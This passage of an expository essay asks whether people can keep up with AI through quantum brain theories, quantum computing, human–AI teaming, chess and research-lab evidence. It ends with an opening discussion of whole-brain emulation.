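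*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* reports that rats took longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, counts such results as evidence for a collective quantum state. They would fit equally well if anaesthetics disturbed microtubules in a purely classical way. Wiest also relies on brain scans that picked up faint signals in time with the heartbeat, which the researchers attributed to entanglement. Critics think that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce the same signals, and Ma and Wang know of no independent replication. In October 2026 supporters were still arguing for a direct measurement. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics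 reversibly weaken the collective glow of microtubules under ultraviolet light, and whether higher doses weaken it more.

The physicist Henry Stapp answered Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). His theory of how thoughts influence the brain depends on decoherence, and he says the theory does not use the effects that quantum computers exploit.

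Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, proposed that the brain might store qubits in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. Each nucleus has a spin, which makes it slightly magnetic and can serve as a qubit. The spin interacts only weakly with its surroundings, so it might decohere slowly. Clusters of calcium and phosphate called Posner molecules might protect several of these spins for a long time. If entangled clusters entered different neurons, bound to other clusters there and broke up, they would release calcium, which makes a neuron release more of its chemical signal. Distant neurons might then fire in step. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares this with a proposed silicon computer that stores qubits in phosphorus nuclei and reads each one through a nearby electron. In the brain, the spins would instead be read through whether two clusters stick together.

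Nobody has yet observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule, and chemists disagree about whether the molecules keep the right shape in the body. One test in mice went against the hypothesis. Researchers deepened anaesthesia by removing calcium and then reversed the effect by putting it back. Calcium-43, whose nucleus has a spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, whose nucleus has none. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that even if Fisher's mechanism exists, it might change how readily neurons signal but would hardly provide anything like quantum computing.

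Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, come closest to linking these theories with enhancement. Hartmut Neven, who works on quantum computers at Google, and his colleagues suggest that an experience occurs whenever a superposition forms, and that people might one day expand their experience by connecting their brains to quantum computers. They begin with xenon, an anaesthetic gas. Its isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in nuclear spin, so if they differ in strength as anaesthetics, spin may be the reason. An earlier study found such a difference, though Ma and Wang note that it could come from a kind of spin chemistry unrelated to Posner molecules. Neven's group plans to repeat the test on fruit flies and on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory. According to *Quantum-Inspired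 and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, the results are still to come.

Proving any of these theories would not by itself help people catch up with AI. Any quantum effects in the brain were already present when researchers measured how fast people type, how much they remember and how well they play chess. If microtubules let people run quantum algorithms, somebody should be able to factor a 600-digit number mentally, and nobody can. Engineers would have to strengthen the quantum process or connect it to something else, and they would first need to know that it exists.

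### Quantum-like models of judgment

*Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition* (Khrennikov, 2026) distinguishes "genuine quantum" theories, which require quantum physics in the brain, from "quantum-like" ones, which use only its mathematics. The quantum-like approach starts from experiments in which people break the rules of ordinary probability. In one well-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students whether they would repeat an even bet. Of the students who imagined they had won the first bet, 69% would play again, as would 59% of those who imagined they had lost. When they had to decide without knowing the result, only 36% would.

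By the ordinary rule, the last figure should lie between the other two, at 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64. Quantum probability adds another term, for interference:

P(A) = P(B)P(A|B) + P(not B)P(A|not B) + 2 cos θ √[P(B)P(A|B) × P(not B)P(A|not B)].

Here A means playing again, B means having won, and P(A|B) is the probability of playing again after a win. With the students' answers, the extra term equals 0.638 × cos θ, and the formula gives 36% if cos θ is about −0.44. Because θ can be chosen freely, the formula can fit many results. The approach explains something only if a value or rule taken from one experiment also predicts the results of others.

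A pocket calculator can do this calculation, so it doesn't need a quantum computer. Khrennikov suggests that networks of ordinary neurons, firing in rhythms, could produce such probabilities. He also proposes "quantum-like AI" that would run on classical computers and make robots behave more like people, but he doesn't expect it to make them faster. People whose choices follow the interference formula don't gain computing power from it, and an AI developer who found the formula useful could program it.

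### What a quantum computer does

Describing the state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of *n* zeros and ones. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability that a measurement will produce that string. Measuring the qubits produces only one string, so a computer that put every possible answer into superposition and then measured them would get one at random. Quantum algorithms are useful because amplitudes can be negative as well as positive. Two routes to a wrong answer can cancel each other, as the crest of one wave cancels the trough of another, while routes to the right answer add up. Programmers know how to arrange this for only some problems.

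In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers quickly. His algorithm uses the fact that when successive powers of a number are divided by the number to be factored, the remainders repeat. For example, dividing the powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the period is 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a quantum computer can find it by making the amplitudes of wrong periods cancel. The work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits. The work in the best known classical methods grows faster than any fixed power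 of the number of digits, although nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

For searching, the gain is much smaller. Lov Grover's algorithm of 1996 finds one marked item among *N* in about

(π/4) √*N*

steps, where a classical search takes *N*/2 checks on average. It starts with equal amplitudes for all the items. Each step reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about their average. With four items, each amplitude starts at ½. Reversing one of them lowers the average to ¼, and reflecting about ¼ turns −½ into 1 and ½ into 0. A single step has found the item with certainty. Longer lists take more steps because each one adds only about 2/√*N* to the marked amplitude.

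Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that the quadratic gain from Grover's algorithm is the best possible for this kind of search, according to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). Some other problems without helpful structure allow a larger gain. Microsoft (2020) announced a proof that the largest possible gain for unstructured problems is a fourth power, measured by the number of times the algorithm looks something up. At that limit, a quantum computer could replace a trillion lookups with about a thousand.

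### Why large speed-ups need structure

Shor's algorithm works because the remainders it takes as input repeat at a fixed interval, a regularity that almost no random list of numbers has. Researchers had long suspected that every exponential speed-up needs some such regularity, at least when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned part of this suspicion into a precise conjecture in 2009.

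They considered the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes", as a function of its input bits. If the algorithm looks up *T* bits, this probability is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*, which means that no term multiplies more than 2*T* of the bits together. They conjectured that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. If they are right, a classical computer could look up the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat until the remaining bits hardly mattered.

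Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved it in November. For a polynomial of degree *d* with values between 0 and 1 and a variance of ε, some bit has an influence of at least (ε/*d*)⁷. It follows that a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes", to within an error of ε and on all but a share δ of inputs, with at most

(4*T*)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)

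lookups. An unreleased Anthropic model found the proof, with software that David Turturean had built at the company Physical Superintelligence, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it.

The theorem rules out an exponential gap between quantum and classical lookups for yes-or-no questions about typical inputs, but in practice it leaves room for large speed-ups. With ten quantum lookups and 10% for both ε and δ, the formula allows 6.6×10³⁴ classical lookups. Doubling *T* multiplies the limit by 256, which is modest growth by the standards of the subject, but a speed-up far short of exponential could still be very valuable. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), written by one of the conjecture's two originators, says that the proof excludes only speed-ups that most experts had never expected. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or simulations of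 physics and chemistry, and it doesn't cover problems that ask for an example instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that some of these problems allow an exponential gain even on random data.

A quantum co-processor would therefore help a chemist calculate the energy of a molecule far more than it would help a historian search an archive. Most things people want to think about faster, such as an argument or a business plan, have no known structure that a quantum algorithm can use.

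### Storage in qubits

In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that nobody can retrieve more than *n* classical bits from *n* qubits. (If the sender and receiver already share entangled qubits, the limit is 2*n*.) Describing the state of 300 qubits takes 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, amplitudes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but only 300 bits can be retrieved from them, enough for about 37 letters of ordinary computer text. Retrievably storing the 4×10¹⁴ bits in the lowest of the three synaptic totals for a brain would therefore take 4×10¹⁴ qubits, and a few ordinary drives could store the same amount.

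The laws of physics also prevent anyone from copying an unknown quantum state. One of the main advantages of AI is the ability to save, duplicate and restart a mind at will, but this would not extend to anything an AI kept in qubits. An AI that stored its working memory in qubits would be more like a person in this respect.

Holevo's limit applies to retrieving data, but a memory can be useful without returning everything that went into it. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* describes a method from 2026 that reads a stream of ordinary data, turns the qubits very slightly for each item and then discards the item. The qubits end up holding a summary that can answer certain questions, such as which of two classes a new example belongs to. A classical machine provably needs exponentially more memory to reach the same accuracy, or else far more data and time. In tests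 on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits replaced between 10,000 and a million times as much classical memory.

This is the strongest case so far for quantum machine learning. It gets around the main obstacle, which was that quantum algorithms need data in superposition but real-world data arrives one item at a time. However, making ten times as many quantum lookups takes a hundred times as much data. The proven gains are in classifying data and finding its main patterns, and according to Quantum Frontiers, they don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models. If such a use appears, it will help those who process huge streams of data. A person reading a page takes in perhaps 45 bits a second and isn't short of memory for the incoming data.

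### The hardware in late 2026

Most of these algorithms need qubits that almost never have errors, but real qubits have them often. Error correction addresses this by spreading one reliable, or logical, qubit over many physical ones and constantly checking them for errors. In December 2024, Google showed with its Willow chip that adding physical qubits can make a logical qubit more reliable, even though each added qubit can itself fail. Khrennikov uses a rule of thumb of 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, though newer error-correction methods need fewer.

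By that rule, the 60 logical qubits for machine learning would take about 60,000 physical ones. Codebreaking, for which Quantum Frontiers gives a best estimate of a thousand logical qubits, would take about a million. In July 2025, SciTechDaily reported that a team led by Daniel Lidar at the University of Southern California had achieved an exponential speed-up on two IBM processors with 127 physical qubits each, which it ran remotely through the cloud. The computer had to find a hidden pattern in a function, a version of Simon's problem with no known practical use.

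Progress since then has made some cautious people more optimistic. Aaronson (2025), who has spent years correcting exaggerated claims about quantum computers, called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected machine will run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. In 2026 Quantum Frontiers still described machines able to run its machine-learning method as a near-future prospect. It added that firm evidence for a large quantum advantage in practical work was limited to a few areas, such as simulating quantum materials and breaking codes. In December 2026 a person could rent time on a small, error-prone quantum co-processor, but would find little use for it in daily life.

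### Searching a trillion items

Error correction also makes a quantum computer slow, because it has to keep checking its qubits between operations. To see how much this matters, suppose a person has one error-corrected quantum processor and an AI has only classical ones. Both are searching 10¹² candidates for the only one that passes a certain test, with no clue to where it is. Grover's algorithm takes about 785,000 steps. A classical search takes 5×10¹¹ checks on average, about 640,000 times as many.

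If testing one candidate takes 1,000 sequential operations, an ordinary processor core, which might do a billion operations a second, would check a million candidates a second. An error-corrected quantum processor might do perhaps 100,000 operations a second, enough for 100 Grover steps, and would finish the search in 2 hours and 11 minutes. The quantum speed is a guess, and a generous one because it ignores the extra work of undoing each test before the next step. One ordinary core would need almost six days, but 64 cores would match the quantum processor's time.

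The two sides take equally long when

*N* = (π*R*τ/2)²,

where *R* is the number of candidates the classical side checks per second and τ is the time for one Grover step, here a hundredth of a second. The table applies this to larger collections of hardware. For NVIDIA's Rubin chip it uses the peak 64-bit rate of 3.3×10¹³ operations a second.

| Classical hardware | Average time for 10¹² items | List length at which the quantum processor draws level | Time for a list of that length |
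|---|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 5.8 days | 2.5×10⁸ | 2 minutes |
| 64 cores | 2.2 hours | 10¹² | 2.2 hours |
| 1,000 cores | 8 minutes | 2.5×10¹⁴ | 34 hours |
| 1 Rubin chip | 15 seconds | 2.7×10¹⁷ | 47 days |
| 40,000 Rubin chips | 0.4 milliseconds | 4.3×10²⁶ | 5,200 years |

The speed of a single AI chip thus outweighs the quadratic speedup many times over. The quantum processor would be faster on a long enough list, but a list long enough for it to beat a large data centre would take both of them too long to search to be useful. Doubling the classical hardware makes the break-even list four times as long.

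Adding quantum processors is an inefficient way to speed up the search. If 100 of them each search a hundredth of the list, each still needs a tenth as many steps as one processor searching the whole list. The search is therefore only ten times faster, whereas 100 classical chips would make it 100 times faster. Faster quantum operations would help more. If they were a thousand times faster, the search would take just under 8 seconds, which is less time than one Rubin chip would need but about the same as two.

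These figures also apply only if the computer can generate each candidate from its number, as it can with passwords or chemical formulas. If the items are in an ordinary database, the computer has to load them first, which means reading all 10¹² of them. A classical program would find the right one during that same read.

The slow link to the brain makes almost no difference here, because identifying one item out of 10¹² takes only 40 bits, which a person can take in within four seconds at 10 bits a second. The person falls behind because the quantum hardware is slow and the AI systems have so many chips.

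### When both sides have the machine

The example gave the quantum processor only to the person, but an AI could use one too, which weakens quantum computing as a way to catch up. Users send instructions to a quantum computer over a network and get back ordinary bits, as Lidar's team did, so the machine doesn't need to be near a brain. An AI can do this at least as easily as a person. If both have the same machine, both can factor the same numbers and simulate the same molecules, but the AI keeps its other advantages, including a higher-bandwidth link.

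The benefit of the wider link depends on the task. Suppose a project needs 1,000 quantum calculations, each depending on a judgment about the one before. If each calculation takes a second and the person spends nine seconds reading a 40-bit answer and giving a 50-bit instruction, the project takes almost three hours. An AI that exchanges the same bits in a millisecond would finish in about 17 minutes, not counting the time either spends thinking. If each calculation takes two hours, the person's nine seconds add only about 0.1 per cent to the total. The person's slower link therefore becomes a greater handicap as quantum computers get faster and more useful.

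People with exclusive access to quantum computers would have a real lead over an AI with only classical hardware. A government might reserve the machines for licensed people, for example, or a company might keep the best one for its own chemists. The lead would mostly be on problems where quantum computers give an exponential speedup, since an AI with enough chips can make up for a quadratic one. It would also be hard to protect. Licensed users would be tempted to let an AI write their programs and interpret the results, and the owner would have to forbid this even though it makes the machine more useful. Because the lead would come from a rule about access, it would end when the rule was lifted.

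The direct quantum link between brain and quantum computer that Neven and colleagues imagine could matter too, if brains turned out to contain long-lived qubits. A person might then share an entangled state with the computer, which no classical chip can do. But Holevo's limit would still apply to what the person could read out of that state and report, and an AI's owner could give the AI qubits as well. AI systems might also be able to use Fisher's mechanism. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* points out that even if the brain doesn't use such chemistry, it seems technically possible to build artificial systems that do.

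Penrose's idea would give people a more lasting advantage, because it requires something that no computer can reproduce, not even a quantum computer, which a classical computer can simulate given enough time and memory. If he is right, human understanding depends on physics that nobody has yet put into a machine, and AI might lack that understanding however many processors it had. He thought this would show in mathematics. By the end of 2026, however, AI models on classical chips had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Penrose's supporters can answer that a model may find a proof without understanding it, but if machines can prove theorems without that understanding, it gives people little advantage in mathematics.

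## Human–machine teams and the slowest step

If a person and an AI can rent the same chips and the same quantum computer, the equipment gives neither an advantage, so the person has to add something the AI lacks on its own. A pair might do better than the AI alone because the person notices what the AI misses, or worse because the AI has to wait for the person and people sometimes overrule it when it is right.

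### Adding a brain to a machine

The most hopeful view is that the two capacities simply add up. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares ways for people to keep pace with AI. One is a brain–computer interface with machines attached. Another is to join laboratory-grown brain tissue (organoids) to the living brain. In both cases the enhanced person's capacity to process information is

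Φ = Φ(brain) + ΔΦ,

where ΔΦ is whatever the machine or the tissue adds. The brain's own term stays the same, but ΔΦ can grow with the number and quality of the added parts. Given good enough engineering, Kitamura sees "no effective upper limit".

If this is right and the AI has the same machine, the AI has ΔΦ and the person has ΔΦ plus one brain, so the person is always ahead, but only by one brain. With a machine equal to ten brains, the person's lead is 10%. With a machine equal to a million, the lead is a ten-thousandth of one per cent, and nearly all the thinking happens outside the person's head.

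Addition also assumes that a brain and a machine can work on a problem as one system. Kitamura drops this assumption for the task of giving consent. Any processing that decides whether consent is valid has to happen in the user's own brain. A machine can help, but the brain can't exchange more information with it than the brain can process. The brain therefore limits the person's capacity to consent, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, and concludes that interfaces alone will eventually fall short. People would then need organoids as well, and larger organoids bring a greater risk of changing who the person is. Combining interfaces with organoids would require less tissue than using organoids alone, and so carry less of that risk.

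The argument about consent seems to apply much more widely. A surgeon's judgment or a novelist's choice of ending must also pass through that person's brain to be their own, and the link measured so far carries only about 10 bits a second. In this model, the limit doesn't apply to organoids because they count as part of the brain. But an organoid would also have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain, and nobody knows how well the two would work together.

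### Two hours in a forty-hour job

Amdahl's law applies to teams as well as to processors, because the part of a job that a machine can't speed up limits the speed of the whole job. Suppose a market study takes an analyst 40 hours, and an AI can take over all but two of them. The analyst spends those two hours, 5% of the job, answering the AI's questions and choosing between drafts. The last column of the table shows the case where the AI could do the analyst's part too, equally well and with the same gain in speed.

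| Speed of the AI compared with the analyst | Time for the team | Team's speed-up | Time for the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.8 hours | 6.9 | 4 hours |
| 100 times | 2 hours 23 minutes | 16.8 | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 2 hours 2 minutes | 19.6 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 hours | 20.0 | 0.14 seconds |

The team can never be more than 20 times as fast as the analyst was alone, because the analyst's two hours remain. Removing the analyst would save less than a third of the time with the slowest AI in the table, but would make the job 51 times faster with an AI 1,000 times as fast as the analyst. The faster the AI, the larger the share of time saved by removing the person, provided that the AI can do the person's part.

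An enhancement that doubled the analyst's speed would raise the limit from 20 to 40, a much larger effect than any further improvement in the AI could have. Halving the analyst's workload would have the same effect, and reducing work, for example by cutting meetings, is easier than enhancing a brain through surgery.

Software companies already use AI to write code faster than people can review it. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that LinearB, a company that measures programmers' productivity, studied 2.7 million proposed code changes from 253 organisations in 2026. Changes written by AI agents waited over five times as long for review as other changes. Even so, developers who used AI on at least three-quarters of their programming days got 96% more changes accepted each week than a year earlier, while those who worked without AI got 3.6% fewer.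 The wait for review seems to have reduced the gain without cancelling it, though frequent users of AI may differ from other programmers in other ways.

Slow reviewers only partly explain the wait. Large changes made with AI were 2.6 times as big as large changes made without it, and often nobody was clearly responsible for getting an agent's work approved. Some of the agents' work may also have been worse than people's. Even at the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes became part of the software within 30 days, against 92% of people's. At the weaker ones, only 37% of agents' changes did. LinearB sells a product meant to fix this, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

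### When the person isn't the bottleneck

The 5% in the example depends on how the work is divided, and it can shrink as jobs get bigger. Someone might spend ten minutes describing a project that would take a person 1,000 hours. The person's share is then one part in 6,000, and the team could in principle be 6,000 times as fast as a person alone. Amdahl's law hardly matters for such jobs, but the AI does practically all the work.

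People can also avoid waiting by supervising several jobs at once. By mid-October 2026, over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. In the market-study example, an analyst who always had another study to work on could reach the full 20-fold speed-up with an AI only 19 times as fast. The AI would finish its 38 hours of work on one study in the two hours that the analyst spent on another. But a 40-hour week would still produce only 20 studies, because each would need two hours of the analyst's attention.

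Amdahl's law also assumes that the result is the same however the team divides the work, but the results often differ. A nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that the records still list. If the AI lacks this information, its treatment plan will be wrong however quickly it arrives, so waiting for the nurse is worthwhile. Waiting for a person is also worthwhile when machines make mistakes that people don't. An early reply to Musk's plan for merging with AI, published in The Conversation, gives an example from image recognition. Changing less than 1% of a picture of a person could make a system report a bicycle, an error that a human airport guard would not make.

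The article also predicted that this kind of help would become less useful as machines improved, and that there might be less and less reason to include people at all. Something like that has happened in chess.

### What happened in chess

In June 2005 the chess server Playchess held a freestyle tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked, from books to computers to grandmasters. The favourite was Hydra, a machine in Abu Dhabi with special chess hardware. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version that played without human involvement scored 3.5 points out of 8 in the main event, and a 32-processor version with a human helper scored 4. Neither qualified for the quarter-finals. An unknown entry called ZackS scored 6.5, a point more than anyone else, and went on to win the $10,000 first prize.

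The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, though some people had suspected that Garry Kasparov was behind the team. The two explained their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1381. By the standard rating formula, Cramton alone could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500. In the final, the pair beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had help, by 2.5 to 1.5.

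Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary PCs, one borrowed from Cramton's father. For each move they usually picked no more than three candidates, based on their own experience or on what the chess programs agreed on. They each analysed different lines, and when one found a promising continuation, they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. Stephen had already played more than 10,000 games with engines on the server, so they knew how each program tended to evaluate certain kinds of position. They also believed they could see past the "horizon effect", which makes a program misjudge a position because the trouble lies just beyond the point where it stops calculating. In the only decisive game of the final, nearly every engine recommended a pawn move on move 23. They moved the queen instead, because Dobrov's only sensible plan would then require him to misplace his own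 queen, and they won the game.

The amateurs evidently knew less about chess than many of their opponents but more about chess programs, which helped because the programs of 2005 had weaknesses that an experienced user could recognise. It is harder to say how much it helped, because eight games is a small sample. Comparing the two Hydras doesn't show the value of a human helper either, since the larger one was running a new version that had been installed two days before the event and not fully tested.

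Teams with strong hardware soon did better. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team running Hydra won the next event, and that the runner-up was Vasik Rajlich, the author of the chess engine Rybka. By the time Naroditsky wrote *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, people were asking whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between Rybka and a stronger engine. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played two games against Stockfish with Rybka's help in 2014, drawing one and losing the other.

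That match gave the person the weaker machine. In correspondence chess, everybody can have the best one. Players have days to think about a move, and the main international federation allows engines. At the top level, almost every game now ends in a draw. A player who could still regularly improve on an engine's moves should win more often than that. However, a well-played game of chess is probably a draw, as in noughts and crosses, so once both sides play almost perfectly, we can't tell from the results who contributed what. The results do show that a person can add very little that would change the score.

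### Knowing when to overrule the machine

Few tasks are as well defined as chess, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It drew 370 comparisons from them and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference in scores divided by their typical spread.

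| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |

An effect of +0.64 means that the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one, if scores follow a bell curve. AI assistants look good in this comparison, but the teams did worse on average than their better member working alone, and the loss was largest where that member was the AI. The gain for creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though it differed clearly from the loss for decisions.

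In over 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final choice. The team's accuracy in such a system is

accuracy = *A* + *q* × (*H* − *M*),

where *A* is the accuracy of the AI alone and *q* is the share of cases in which the person overrules it. *H* and *M* are the shares of those cases in which the person and the AI, respectively, were right. The person doesn't have to be better than the AI overall. They only have to be right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it.

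One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, so adding people to the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

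If the mistakes of people and the AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and someone who always knew which to trust would have reached those scores. People came fairly close on birds, but on reviews they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, people become worse at supervising an AI just as it overtakes them. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

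These experiments mostly tested AI systems that gave a single suggestion, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Current models can discuss a case at length, check a person's reasoning or do the whole task. The study also could not include work that neither side could do alone, where a team might help most. Only three of the experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results the true figure could easily be negative. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what a team can do in late 2026. The difference between the hotel reviews and the birds will probably last longer, because it depends on people's judgment of their own ability and not on the kind of AI.

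### AI research in 2026

The companies that build the leading models now offer a test of how much people still add, because their researchers have the best machines available and know them well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

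On more than half of the shorter tasks, then, somebody still had to correct the agent, guide it or take over. Even work that looks complete takes time to check, because it can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The success rates also depend on which tasks people assign. Staff may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the figures understate the progress.

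People also supplied most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on the first stage of training had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions, but one was not at all sure this would last long.

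In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents for three months. This shows how much staff value the agents. To measure how much researchers add to the agents' work, OpenAI would have to ask the opposite question, or give the same tasks to agents with and without a researcher.

According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed work from a person in September. Staff delegated the other 11.9% entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

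Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. If writing code took up 30% of a researcher's week and AI reduced that to nothing, the research would go only 1.4 times as fast. The remaining work would also take up a larger share of the time. In the market study example, the analyst's two hours are 5% of the original job, but 34% of the total time with an AI ten times as fast and 84% with one 100 times as fast. In September, OpenAI wrote that it expected the tasks hardest to automate in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

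In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The company's own index of its models' abilities had risen 30% faster after 1 April than before, but the difference could have been due to chance. He also said that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of concern about losing control.

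This affects how to interpret the 88%. A person may work on a code change because the agent would otherwise get it wrong, or because the company wants somebody to understand and approve the change. Both slow the work down. The person improves the code only in the first case, though the second may still be a very good reason to wait.

### Would the AI do as well alone?

The "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues set aside can separate the two cases when applied to a single task. Researchers would give the task to the AI alone and to the AI with the best available people, with the same computing budget. If the results are virtually the same, the people are adding no cognitive work.

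People should be free to accept the AI's answer unchanged, so that a team with good judgment need never be less accurate than the AI. A team that does worse, as with the hotel reviews, has people who don't know when to defer to it. Training or a rule about when to defer might correct this, but no such rule would give people an advantage over the AI unless they also know or notice something its answer doesn't take into account.

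By this test people add almost nothing to the best chess programs. They clearly added something in the bird experiment, and they probably still do in AI research, where agents fail at more than half of even the shorter tasks. Enhancement could matter most in work where people still contribute. A drug or an implant that helped a researcher choose better experiments would improve a team only until the AI could choose as well on its own. Genewein and colleagues point out that the tasks that still require people become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them.

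Even then, people would have to decide what is worth producing. An AI might design a better kitchen than any architect, but it has to learn whether the owner would prefer a large table or a second oven. The owner can tell it in a few words, but judging the results takes longer. If the AI draws up 300 designs in a minute, the owner needs 50 minutes to give each one ten seconds, and a faster AI would not shorten that. The owner might ask the AI to narrow the choice to five, which works well if it has already learned what the owner likes.

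## Human minds run on machine hardware

A homeowner who takes 50 minutes to look through 300 kitchen designs can't speed up their neurons. Whole-brain emulation would replace those neurons with a program. A computer running the emulation at a thousand times normal speed would look through the designs in three seconds, and its operators could copy the emulation, save it or move it to better hardware, as they can with an AI. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain.

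### From a brain to a running program

Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive, because they will need the recordings to tune a model and later to check it. After the animal dies, they harden the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as two neurons joined into one. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

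Modellers then choose equations for the neurons and synapses, run the network on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body. They compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats these steps as a loop, since each mismatch shows researchers what to measure next.

They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well. If asked about a childhood holiday that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday if she did. Developers can already build the imitation, but it would not give her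 a faster mind.

An emulation needs more than a connectome. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates scanning, which captures the state of a particular brain, from working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. A scan without those rules is like a file of AI weights without the program that runs them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists some of what a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

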